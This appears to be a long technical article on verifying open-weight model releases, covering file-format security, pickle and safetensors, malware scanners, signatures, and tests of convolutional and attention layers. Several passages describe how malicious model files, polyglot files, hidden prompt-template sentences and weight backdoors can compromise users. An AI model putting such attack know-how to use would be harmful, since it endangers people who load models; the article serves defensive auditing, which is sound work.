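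Most of the guarantees still hold. The router always picks six experts, so the amount of computation per token remains predictable, and no expert can open a file. But testing becomes less informative, because V4 Flash uses about 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for any one token, and an expert that the router rarely picks might hardly contribute to a whole series of tests.

The model's use of six experts per token is a setting. AutoTrust AI Lab's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 4E* is a version that uses four and leaves all the weights unchanged. By the lab's own assessment, accuracy stayed the same or improved on its benchmarks. A user who compared only the weight files would conclude that the two models were identical, although they perform different computations.

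### What the surrounding software adds

A forward pass ends with a list of scores. Separate code then chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Carlini's program always takes the token with the highest score, while most chat software draws one at random according to probabilities computed from the scores.

This surrounding code can be much larger than the code for the network itself. DwarfStar 4, an engine that a programmer known as antirez built only for V4 Flash, also includes a server and a coding agent. According to antirez's description, the model calls a tool by writing text in a special format. The server detects this text and converts it into a structured request, which the agent software carries out, for example by editing a file.

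The server also influences what the model writes. When the model writes the fixed parts of a request, such as tags and brackets, the server always picks the most probable token so that other programs can read the request. It uses the user's settings for the request's content. The software that speeds up the forward pass can also save the stored results for earlier tokens to disk.

The network itself only multiplies and adds, but when a user gives a model access to a command line, a few words of output can delete a folder. That user also has to check the agent software, which is an ordinary program with the usual branches and side effects. In this case, antirez says GPT-5.5 helped a great deal with the code, and he describes the engine as beta quality and the agent as alpha quality.

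### The code of a 2026 model

GPT-2 is a flattering example, because it is old and small. The copy of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro release on Hugging Face shows how the code has changed since:

| | GPT-2 small (2019) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the file that defines the network | 174 | 827 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | nearly all | 49 billion |
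| Longest input, in tokens | 1,024 | 1 million |

The file that defines DeepSeek's network is nearly five times as long as GPT-2's, while the model has about 13,000 times as many parameters. DeepSeek's release also includes a 536-line file of kernels, which are routines that carry out operations on a graphics processor. GPT-2's code leaves this job to TensorFlow. Two more files, totaling 323 lines, convert the weights and generate text. Another 744 lines turn chat messages into the format the model expects and interpret its replies. In total, the release has 2,430 lines of Python, excluding tests.

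The lines of V4's code are also harder to follow than GPT-2's. GPT-2 adds the result of each step to a single stream of numbers. The V4 models keep four parallel streams and mix them in every layer, using a small table of numbers that the code calculates as it runs. According to the Hugging Face documentation, the code repeats a procedure a set number of times to make each row and column of this table add up to 1. V4 also has three kinds of attention instead of one, and a setting determines which layer uses which, so a reader who has learned one block can't assume that the rest are the same.

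The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, say that V4's attention may look intricate at first but that its principles are straightforward once examined systematically. Their judgment is informed by having implemented it, but they are also far more experienced than most people who download a model. The basic properties still carry over from GPT-2. The layers run in a fixed order, and each loop in the procedure for mixing the streams has a set length.

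Longer code leaves more room for surprises. Kimi K3, another open-weight model from 2026, has a model code file of more than 1,100 lines. In Hugging Face's *Modeling code*, a user building a small test version of the model lists six problems with the code. One is that it replaces the requested attention routine with a particular fast one, so the model fails on machines without that routine. The user traced this to a block around line 1114 and posted a patch.

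## Is a model file only data, or can it run code?

Opening a model file can run code, depending on the file's format, so anyone who opens one to check the names and shapes of its weight tables can't assume that this only reads numbers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scanning model files for malware, divides the formats into two groups. Data-based formats can only hold values in a fixed arrangement. Code-based formats also hold instructions for rebuilding the model, which the loading program carries out.

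### How a pickle file runs code

The best-known code-based format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. To save the date 7 October 2026, for example, Python writes instructions that amount to this:

1. Import `date` from the module `datetime`.
2. Take the four bytes that encode this date.
3. Call `date` with these bytes.
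4. Stop and return the result.

PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, has traditionally saved weights in the same way, with `date` replaced by a function that rebuilds a table of numbers. But the file can name almost any function on the user's computer, including functions that delete files or start other programs. An attacker doesn't have to put program code in the file, because pickle stores functions only by name. The documentation of Python's *pickle* module therefore tells users never to load pickle data from an untrusted source.

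Attackers have exploited this. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious models on Hugging Face that stole login details, collected information about the computer or gave an outsider remote control of it. It cites a study in which the rate of malicious uploads grew fivefold within a year. Almost all malicious models on the site use pickle.

Newer models use pickle much less. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of the repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found them in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3 per cent) created between July 2025 and June 2026. The drop is smaller than it looks, because the earlier count covers repositories of any age, and most of the old ones are still online. The newer group includes a pickle model from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

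### The bytes of a safetensors file

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. It is now the default on the company's site, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies three parts for a file: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header, and the raw numbers.

Suppose that a file contains a single table called `w`, with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers. Its header is one line of text:

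```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}
```

`F32` stands for 32-bit numbers, which take up four bytes each. The two offsets are the start and end of the table within the raw numbers. The line has 57 characters, and the library adds seven spaces to reach a multiple of eight. If the table contains the numbers 1 to 6, the whole file looks like this:

| Size | Bytes | Meaning |
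|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | the header is 64 bytes long (40 in hexadecimal) |
| 64 bytes | the line above and seven spaces | name, type, shape and position of the table |
| 12 bytes | `00 00 80 3f 00 00 00 40 00 00 40 40` | first row: 1, 2, 3 |
| 12 bytes | `00 00 80 40 00 00 a0 40 00 00 c0 40` | second row: 4, 5, 6 |

The file is 96 bytes long, and a reader can account for every byte. The loader checks that the shape and the offsets agree (2 × 3 × 4 = 24), that the tables leave no gaps, and that the header is no larger than 100 MB. A header may contain free text, but the format has no instruction that makes the loader call a function.

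The layout also lets a user inspect a model before downloading it. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to request only the first eight bytes of the GPT-2 file and then only the header. The page gives a total of 137,022,720 numbers for this file, 12,582,912 more than the 124,439,808 weights that follow from the configuration. The extra numbers are 12 tables of 1,024 × 1,024, one for each block. They hold the masks that stop a position from attending to later ones, and training never changes them. They are harmless, but a user can only tell by looking at the names and shapes in the header.

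### The safetensors audit

A bug in the loader could still allow a crafted file to run code. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI therefore commissioned an audit from the security company Trail of Bits. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity.

The most notable problem was that anyone could append data to a file without making it invalid. The auditors used this to build files that were valid both as safetensors and in the format of Keras, another machine learning library. Two programs could then load different models from the same file, so a person might inspect one model and run the other. The loader now rejects files with extra data at the end. Hugging Face fixed nine of the ten problems. It left the last, which concerned empty tables, because a fix would have broken compatibility with other libraries.

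EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code, but notes that nobody can prove there are none. Two consultants spent a week reviewing a version from March 2023. A week is short, but the library had only about 400 lines of code at one point, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format for scientific data. The audit is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about the library's current code.

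Converting an old model to safetensors is riskier than loading a converted one. The conversion tool has to load the pickle file first, which runs any code hidden in it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step in response. According to The Hacker News, the security company HiddenLayer later reported that a malicious model could take over Hugging Face's online conversion service and tamper with other models submitted to it. A converted file is safe to load, but its weights may have been altered if the computer that converted it was compromised.

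### Models saved as programs

Some frameworks save a model's weights together with a computation graph, which describes the model's operations and the data that pass between them. This is convenient because the user needs no separate inference code, but it also means that the file contains a program.

The security policy for TensorFlow, the Google library that OpenAI's GPT-2 code uses, has a section headed "TensorFlow models are programs". It advises users to assume that loading an untrusted graph amounts to running arbitrary code. According to an earlier version of the policy, a running graph may read and write files, send data over a network and start other processes. GPT-2's forward pass does none of these, but a saved graph could include a file operation between two matrix multiplications.

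According to *PAIT TF 300*, Palo Alto Networks' scanner flags graphs that contain operations from outside TensorFlow's standard set. The code for these operations runs when somebody uses the model. But an attacker may not need such operations. *My model is malware to you* (2025) presents an attack that misuses capabilities already in TensorFlow.

Hugging Face's comparison of formats nevertheless marks SavedModel, TensorFlow's format for saved graphs, as safe. Its author calls the comparison "very personal and probably biased". TensorFlow's developers know their own format better, so their warning should carry more weight. In 2025, Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks that used SavedModel.

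TensorFlow can also save only the values, in a file called a checkpoint. The risk then depends on the program that uses the checkpoint. For example, if the program builds a file path from text stored in the checkpoint, a malicious checkpoint could make it write to the wrong place.

### Custom code and prompt templates

A release can contain a safe weight file and unsafe Python code next to it. If Hugging Face's Transformers library doesn't support an architecture, it can download and run the developer's own model code, provided that the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. This code can do anything on the computer that the user can. PyTorch's developers, like TensorFlow's, state plainly that "Pytorch models are programs" in the project's *SECURITY.md*.

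A programmer can read such code before running it, even when it is as long as Kimi K3's. But the developer can change the code later, so a user who has reviewed one version should set the library to download only that version.

Most chat models also come with a prompt template, which turns a conversation into the single text that the model continues. Developers usually write it in Jinja, a template language with conditions and loops, so it is a small program that runs with every message. The Transformers library runs it in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block its access to files and other programs. Other software for running models has to provide its own protection.

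A template can do harm even inside a sandbox by adding hidden sentences to the prompt, which would change the model's answers without changing any weights. GGUF, a data-based format popular for running models on personal computers, usually stores the template in the same file as the weights. A user who inspects only the tables of weights would miss the template.

### Restricted loading

Users who can't avoid pickle can limit what it does by using the `weights_only` setting in PyTorch's loading function, which has been on by default since version 2.6 came out in January 2025. According to PyTorch's documentation, the restricted loader calls only the functions it needs to rebuild plain tables of numbers and a few simple types, and a file can't make it import anything else. *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developers' announcement from November 2024, cites an intern's reported attack on computing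 clusters at ByteDance as an example of the danger.

If the loader works correctly, a successful restricted load shows that the file needed nothing beyond this list. The loader has had two serious bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, records that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a file could run commands even with the setting on. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.6. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) records that in versions before 2.10, a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. A user with an outdated version of PyTorch therefore has less protection than the setting's name suggests.

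The restrictions also block harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4 per cent) contained a model that the restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the restrictions off so that their models still load. The text-processing library flair does this, so people who load a model through it may not realise that they have lost the protection.

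Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its models legitimately need. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

### Scanners and false alarms

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it, and Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and displays the results. Qin and colleagues found results for 8,859 files, of which 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Users will probably learn to ignore the warnings if a third of these files carry one and even the most serious warnings are wrong.

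Qin and colleagues also tested three widely used scanners on 706 harmless files and nine files that demonstrated attacks:

| Scanner | Share of files it could scan | False alarms among the harmless files it scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

None of the three scanners could scan the seven attack files that packaged their pickle data in unusual ways. ModelScan scanned the other two, which used a newly discovered technique, and passed both as clean. The false alarm rates may not be typical, because most of the harmless files came from a group that Hugging Face's own scan had failed to process. But false alarms are a general problem for these scanners, because they mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it imports. Models for recognising objects in images, for instance, often import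 a function that attackers also use.

DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, also checks what the file does with each function. It steps through the instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and a language model then judges whether the instructions fit the normal process of rebuilding a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it detected all the malicious files and raised false alarms on 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with PickleScan's rate of 25.4 per cent. However, the researchers assembled the test set themselves and included the new technique they had designed the scanner to catch, and DITTO's performance against attacks nobody has thought of yet is unknown.

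A clean result from any of these scanners covers only what happens while the model file loads. The scanners don't examine what the weights do once the model runs, or the compiled libraries that do the arithmetic.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from the contents of a file. With a good method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit gives a completely different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. If the checksum of a downloaded file matches the published one, the user has the same file as the person who published the checksum. Comparing checksums can reveal a broken download, but it may not reveal an attack, because someone who takes over the developer's account can replace both the file and the published checksum.

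A digital signature closes this gap. The developer computes checksums for all the files in the release, including the configuration and code, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An attacker who controls the download page but doesn't have the private key can't produce a valid signature for a changed model. The user still has to get the public key from a more trustworthy source than the download page.

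A valid signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are harmless. In the XZ Utils case, the attacker was authorized to publish releases, so a valid signature on the compromised version would have been no reason to trust it.

A signature also doesn't show what a model will do. The developer of the tick-tock network could sign the version that repeats tokens, and the signature would be valid. Saved as a safetensors file, this version would have the same size and header as the original. It would load safely and pass every pickle scanner, and so would a large model with a backdoor in its weights. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises developers to test their models for problems such as hallucinations and prompt injection (input text that overrides the user's instructions) and to publish the results.

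## How can a user check that a convolutional layer does what its code says?

After safely loading a model's files, a user can check whether its layers compute what the code states. Convolutional layers, the main component of many image-processing networks, are a good place to start because a few tests can confirm every weight in them.

### The formula

A convolutional layer receives an image as one or more channels, which are grids of numbers of equal size, such as the red, green and blue parts of a photo. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each stop, it multiplies every weight by the number underneath, adds up the products from all channels, and adds a constant called the bias. For filter `f`, the output in row `y` and column `x` is:

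```
out[f, y, x] = bias[f] + sum over c, i, j of
               weight[f, c, i, j] * image[c, s*y + i - p, s*x + j - p]
```

Here `c` runs over the channels, and `i` and `j` run over the rows and columns of the filter, all counted from 0. The stride `s` is the number of pixels the filter moves between outputs. The padding `p` is the width of the border of zeros added around the image.

A filter `k` pixels wide that moves `s` pixels at a time across an image `n` pixels wide, with `p` pixels of padding on each side, gives (n + 2p − k)/s + 1 outputs per row, rounded down. Padding keeps images from shrinking from layer to layer. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers with 5 × 5 filters and no padding reduce a 240 × 240 image to 200 × 200, which has 30 per cent fewer pixels.

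### A worked example

The one-channel image below is bright on the left and dark on the right. The layer has a stride of 1 and no padding or bias.

```
image            filter        output

10 10  0  0      1  0 -1       30 30
10 10  0  0      1  0 -1       30 30
10 10  0  0      1  0 -1
10 10  0  0
```

For the top left output, the filter covers the first three columns of the first three rows. Each row contributes 10×1 + 10×0 + 0×(−1) = 10, so the output is 30. One step to the right, each row contributes 10×1 + 0×0 + 0×(−1) = 10, so the output is again 30. The two lower outputs are also 30 because all rows of the image are the same. If every pixel were 10, every output would be 0, so this filter detects places where the brightness falls from left to right.

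Strictly speaking, the operation in the formula is a cross-correlation. In mathematics, a convolution first flips the filter left to right and top to bottom, which would change all four outputs to −30. The documentation pages for this layer in two neural network libraries, PyTorch (*Conv2d*) and MindSpore, both specify cross-correlation. The difference doesn't matter during training, since a network can learn the flipped weights just as easily, but it does matter to anyone who writes their own code for somebody else's weights.

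With a padding of 1, the same image and filter give 16 outputs:

```
-20  20  20   0
-30  30  30   0
-30  30  30   0
-20  20  20   0
```

The negative numbers on the left come from the edge between the frame's zeros and the bright part of the image, so they don't indicate an edge in the picture itself. A stride of 2 would keep only the first and third outputs of the first and third rows, which are −20, 20, −30 and 30.

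A user can also write the formula as a few nested loops and compare the results with the library's. Birchfield (2026) did this in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and the results differed from PyTorch's by at most 8.88 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, which is rounding error. An AI model wrote most of this textbook, but the book's code is public, so readers can repeat the comparison.

### Counting the weights and checking the bias

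The first layer of ResNet-34, a widely used network for classifying photos, has 64 filters. Each filter has a 7 × 7 grid of weights for each of the three colour channels, so the layer's weight table should have 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 entries. The layer has no bias, which would have added another 64 numbers.

As with GPT-2, a matching weight count doesn't fully verify the layer. Stride and padding change the size of the output but not the number of weights. ResNet-34's first convolutional layer uses a stride of 2 and a padding of 3, so a 224 × 224 photo should give 112 × 112 outputs per filter. A padding of 2 would give 111 × 111.

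An input of all zeros should return the bias at every position, because all the products are zero. The user has to feed these zeros directly to the layer. A black photo may not work, because many networks first subtract an average colour from every photo, which turns black pixels into negative numbers.

### The single-pixel test

If one pixel of an otherwise blank image has the value 1, each output is the bias plus the one weight that lies over that pixel. As the filter slides from left to right, its right column reaches the pixel first and its left column last, and the same happens from top to bottom. The outputs therefore show the filter flipped in both directions:

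```
filter       output for a single bright pixel

1 2 3        9 8 7
4 5 6        6 5 4
7 8 9        3 2 1
```

If the output showed the filter the right way round, the software would be computing a true convolution. The pixel has to be far enough from the border for every part of the filter to reach it, so a 3 × 3 filter without padding needs an image of at least 5 × 5.

At stride 1, one such image per input channel recovers every weight of the layer, since all the filters process the image at once. At stride 2, the filter skips every other position, and a given pixel meets only every other row and column of weights. The user then needs four positions per channel: the original pixel, its neighbour to the right, its neighbour below, and the one diagonally between them. In PyTorch, the test of the first position in ResNet-34's first channel looks like this:

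```python
blank = torch.zeros(1, 3, 15, 15)
image = blank.clone()
image[0, 0, 7, 7] = 1
response = layer(image) - layer(blank)
```

This image recovers 16 of the 49 weights in the first grid of every filter. The other three positions recover the remaining 12, 12 and 9. Twelve images with a single bright pixel each and one blank image are therefore enough to recover all 9,408 weights.

The weight file already contains these numbers, but the test shows whether the running layer uses them in the right places. They can end up in the wrong places when a developer converts a model from one library to another. PyTorch stores the table in the order output channel, input channel, height, width. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes weights in the order horizontal position, vertical position, input channel, output channel. If a conversion program swapped height and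 width, the table would still have the right shape, because 7 × 7 filters are square. But every detector of vertical edges would become a detector of horizontal ones, and the single-pixel test would reveal the swap.

The test doesn't cover mistakes made before the image reaches the layer. For example, Birchfield warns that OpenCV, a common image library, loads photos with the blue channel first, while most other Python software expects red first. If the channels aren't reordered, a correct layer will apply its red weights to the blue channel.

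### Shifting the image

The layer uses the same filters everywhere, so at stride 1, shifting an image two pixels to the right should shift the outputs two places to the right. At stride 2, the same shift should move the outputs one place, but a one-pixel shift can produce quite different numbers. The rule may fail near the borders, where the filter may cover padding and part of the image may have moved out of view. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that no such rule applies to rotating or enlarging an image.

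Pixels at the far border of an image may have no effect on the layer's output. Without padding, a 3 × 3 filter with a stride of 2 fits into a 4 × 4 image only once and doesn't cover the last row or column. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), a tool that runs automated checks on whole models, therefore warns about unused border pixels instead of reporting an error.

Knowing that a layer treats all positions alike helps a user predict how a network will handle untested positions. Birchfield trained two small networks to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image, then tested them on shapes near the corners. Both networks scored 100 per cent on the training images. On the corner images, the convolutional network again scored 100 per cent, while a network with a separate weight for every pixel scored 73.3 per cent. This is a toy example, and the convolutional network also had a final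 step that kept each filter's strongest response and ignored its position, which may have contributed to the result.

### Why so few tests are enough

Apart from its bias, a convolutional layer is linear. Doubling every pixel value in the image doubles the output, and the output for the sum of two images is the sum of their separate outputs. A reader can see this in the formula, which only multiplies pixel values by fixed numbers and adds the results.

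Any image is a sum of single-pixel images, each multiplied by the brightness of its pixel. Because the layer is linear, its responses to these single-pixel images determine its response to every other image. In the worked example, the three bright pixels at the left edge of the patch each contribute 10×1 to the top left output and the other pixels contribute nothing, so a user can calculate that this output is 30 without running the layer on the full image.

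A 224 × 224 photo with three channels has 150,528 numbers, so checking an arbitrary linear map would take that many tests. A convolutional layer takes far fewer because it applies the same filters at every position. For the first layer of ResNet-34, the 12 single-pixel images are enough.

A user who only wants to confirm weights they already have can usually do so with one image of random numbers. They can run the layer on it and compare the outputs with those of their own loops. Two layers of this form with different weights would almost certainly give different outputs on a random image, although rounding error could hide a very small difference.

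No comparable check works for an arbitrary binary. `adder2`, the function from the first section, returns 2 for the input 0 and 3 for the input 1. If a user knew in advance that the function multiplies its input by one constant and adds another, these two results would prove that it always adds 2. Without that knowledge, the function might do anything with the other 4.3 billion inputs.

### What the tests take for granted

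The tests confirm a layer's numbers only if the user has read the layer's form in the code and that code is what runs. Suppose somebody adds a line that makes the layer return a different result whenever the first pixel is exactly 0.7316. The altered layer would pass the count, the blank image, all 12 single-pixel tests and almost certainly the random image, but a user who reads the code would notice the line immediately.

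In a typical model, though, the code for a convolution is a single library call, which passes the work to a compiled kernel. According to PyTorch's documentation, on NVIDIA hardware the layer may use an algorithm whose results vary slightly between runs, unless the user turns this off. The formula describes what the kernel should compute, but the user hasn't read the kernel to confirm that it does.

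The user also has to test the layer by itself. Most networks apply a function such as `relu` soon after a convolution, and `relu` isn't linear. It turns 1 into 1 and −1 into 0, and those results add up to 1, but it turns the sum of 1 and −1 into 0. If the user tested the convolution and `relu` together, every negative weight in a layer without a bias would appear as zero in the output. A whole network contains many such steps, so its outputs for single-pixel images don't determine its output for a photo.

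### What the filters look like

Only the first layer's filters make sense as pictures. Each filter's three grids connect directly to red, green and blue, so a program can display the filter as a tiny colour image. *The Shape of Events* (2026) shows all 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34 and describes two main types. Some have light and dark stripes at a particular angle and respond to edges, like a smoother version of the filter in the worked example. Others change gradually from one colour to a nearly complementary one, such as blue to yellow, and respond to colour contrast.

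Birchfield says that first-layer filters often end up looking like this whatever the network's task. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes an exception, a network that distinguishes natural photos from artificially coloured ones. Its first-layer filters are nearly all sensitive to colour and have no visible orientation.

Orderly-looking filters in the first layer are weak evidence that a network has learned its task. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured how strongly first-layer filters respond to coarse and fine patterns. They also trained networks on photos with random labels, which leave nothing to learn about the objects shown. The response profiles closely matched those of normally trained networks, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 on three datasets. When they left the first layer at its random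 starting values and trained only the later layers, the deeper networks performed about as well as fully trained ones.

Chowers and Weiss attribute the similarity to the statistics of the images and how training adjusts the weights. Neat edge filters therefore suggest that the network was trained on ordinary photos, but they don't show that it can distinguish a cat from a truck.

Layers beyond the first have too many grids to look at. Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* shows the filters of LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its first layer has 32 filters with one grid each, and many of them look like edges. The second layer has 64 filters with 32 grids each, or 2,048 grids in total, and its inputs are activations from the first layer rather than pixels.

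The single-pixel test still works in these layers if the user feeds the artificial images straight to the layer being tested. For example, a layer with 64 input channels, 64 filters of 3 × 3 and a stride of 1 has 36,864 weights, and the user can recover them all from its outputs for 64 single-pixel images and a blank one. But a weight of 0.8 in the grid for channel 17 shows only that the output rises when whatever channel 17 detects is present at that spot. Voss and colleagues compare working out what a channel detects to naming the values in a program's registers during reverse engineering.

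## How can a user check a transformer against its code?

A transformer's code implies rules that its outputs must follow for every text. For example, changing the last word must not affect the logits at earlier positions. A user can test such rules without knowing the correct output for any text. These tests are useful because a transformer, unlike a convolutional layer, isn't linear, so a user can't work out all its outputs from a few simple inputs.

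### The steps of a block

In each block, GPT-2's code carries out these steps for each token:

1. Normalise the 768 numbers that represent the token: subtract their mean, divide by their standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift.
2. Multiply the result by the 768 × 2,304 table. This gives a query, a key and a value of 768 numbers each, which the code divides among 12 heads, so that each head gets 64 numbers of each.
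3. In each head, score every token in the text: multiply the current token's query by the other token's key, entry by entry, and add up the products. Divide each score by 8, the square root of 64.
4. Replace the scores of all later tokens with a huge negative number. This is the causal mask.
5. Turn the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, the same calculation that turns logits into probabilities. The weights add up to 1.
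6. Multiply each token's value by its attention weight and add up the results.
7. Join the results of the 12 heads and multiply them by the 768 × 768 table, which is called the output projection.
8. Add the result to the token's original 768 numbers. This is the residual addition.
9. Normalise again, apply the feed-forward layer (the 768 × 3,072 table, GELU and the 3,072 × 768 table), and add this result as well.

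Roughly speaking, the query encodes what information a token needs, the key what information a token has, and the value the information itself. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, puts the attention calculation into one formula. With the causal mask `M` added, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it reads:

```
attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d + M) V
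```

`Q`, `K` and `V` contain one row per token, and `d` is the length of a key. `M` is 0 where a token may attend and minus infinity where it may not. Code often replaces minus infinity with a number such as −1,000,000,000, which has the same effect.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a similar range whatever the length of the keys. If the entries of the queries and keys vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a sum of 64 products has a standard deviation of 8. Without the division, softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one token, which would make training harder.

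Newer models change some of the steps. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) examines the feed-forward layer of Qwen3-4B. The layer has three tables, and the first two process the same input. The code applies a smooth function called SiLU to one of the two results, multiplies the output by the other result, and passes the product to the third table.

Qwen3-4B also uses RMSNorm, a normalisation that, unlike GPT-2's, doesn't subtract the mean. A user can tell the two apart by adding a constant to the input. Before the learned scaling, GPT-2's normalisation turns both (1, 3) and (11, 13) into (−1, 1), while RMSNorm turns the first pair into (0.45, 1.34) and the second into (0.91, 1.08).

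### One attention step by hand

Suppose a text has two tokens and a head uses two numbers for each query, key and value. The second token's query is (1, 0). The two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and values (1, 0) and (0, 2).

The score for the first token is 1×1 + 0×0 = 1, and the score for the second is 1×0 + 0×1 = 0. Dividing by √2 gives 0.707 and 0. Softmax raises *e* to these powers, which gives 2.028 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 3.028, so the attention weights are 0.670 and 0.330. The output is 0.670 × (1, 0) + 0.330 × (0, 2) = (0.670, 0.660).

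A user can feed these numbers into a model's attention routine. If the routine contains an error, the output often shows which one:

| Routine | Output |
|---|---|
| correct | (0.670, 0.660) |
| doesn't divide the scores | (0.731, 0.538) |
| divides by 2 instead of √2 | (0.622, 0.755) |
| pairs each key with the other token's value | (0.330, 1.340) |

The causal mask makes no difference here because the second token may attend to both tokens. Now suppose the first token's query is (0, 2), which matches the second key. Without the mask, the first token would get weights of 0.196 and 0.804 and an output of (0.196, 1.609). With the mask, it can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value, (1, 0), whatever the second token contains.

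### Changing a later token

The mask leads to a simple test for the complete model. The user runs two texts that differ only in their last token and compares the logits at all earlier positions:

```python
a = torch.randint(0, vocabulary_size, (1, 600))
b = a.clone()
b[0, -1] = (b[0, -1] + 1) % vocabulary_size
change = model(a, use_cache=False).logits - model(b, use_cache=False).logits
print(change[0, :-1].abs().max())
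```

The result should be zero. A larger number means that information from later tokens reaches earlier ones, usually because a mask is missing or off by one position. Such a leak can make a model look better than it is, because many evaluations give the model a finished text and measure how well it predicts each next token, which is easy if the model already has access to that token. The advantage disappears when the model generates its own text, because the next token doesn't exist yet.

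In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) recorded the output of every layer as well as the logits, so that the first layer with a difference shows where the fault is. They inserted 24 faults into each of eight public models, and the test identified the correct layer in all 192 cases. They point out that comparing only the logits is enough to detect a leak but not to locate it. Looking up the models' mask settings revealed none of the faults, because the faults changed the layers' outputs but not the masks, and two of the models have no attention mask.

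Kim and colleagues also found a real leak in Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B. These models combine attention with another type of layer that processes text in chunks of 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H. The code for both models in Hugging Face's Transformers library summed numbers along the wrong axis when passing information between chunks, so later chunks influenced earlier ones. When they corrected the code, the difference fell to exactly zero in both models.

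The source code alone was enough to predict the fault in Nemotron-H. Kim and colleagues already knew about the fault in Zamba2 when they compared six versions of the chunk routine in the library. Two versions differed from the original, and only the models that use them leaked. The optional faster kernels for these models may not have the fault, but the researchers couldn't run them.

A result of zero can also be misleading. The first survey by Kim and colleagues used texts of 48 tokens, which were too short to fill one chunk, so Zamba2 would have passed. The test text should therefore be longer than any chunk or attention window in the model's configuration.

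Three versions of another model, Falcon-H1, showed no differences because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for every text. A user can rule this out by checking that the changed token affects the logits at its own position. Kim and colleagues go further, accepting a result of no differences only if the test also detects a fault they insert into the same loaded model.

Small non-zero differences need further checking. Two other models showed differences of around 0.00001. When Kim and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the later token's embedding, these differences stayed about the same, so the researchers concluded that they were rounding errors. In Zamba2, by contrast, more noise produced a larger difference.

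### Reordering the tokens

In GPT-2, only the mask and the position embeddings depend on the order of the tokens. If a user switches off the mask and fills the position table with zeros, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" must produce the same three sets of logits in a different order. Many newer models replace the position table with RoPE, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. For these models, the user gives every token the same position number instead of zeroing the table.

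The test catches code that mixes up tokens. For example, when splitting the numbers into heads, a programmer may reshape a table instead of swapping two of its axes. The table then has the right shape, but a single row may contain numbers from several tokens.

In the hand calculation, swapping the two tokens swaps both their keys and their values, so the output for the query stays (0.670, 0.660). If a fault swapped the keys but not the values, the output would change to (0.330, 1.340). The same check on a real model needs a small tolerance (the largest difference that still counts as equal), because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

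When the user restores the position information, reordering should change the logits themselves. If it still only reorders them, the model ignores word order.

*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a paper on neural networks for power grids, applies a similar test to the numbering of a grid's connection points. It distinguishes properties that hold for any weights from consistency observed in one trained model, which may fail on the next input. In a transformer without a mask or position information, the reordering rule holds for any weights because it follows from the code.

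### Generating with and without stored results

To write its 101st token, a model needs the keys and values of the first 100. Inference programs store them because recalculating them for every new token would be slow. This is safe because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing anything at earlier positions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) explains that, in each layer, a token's key and value come from multiplying that token's input to the layer by a table of weights. The stored keys and values should therefore match recalculated ones.

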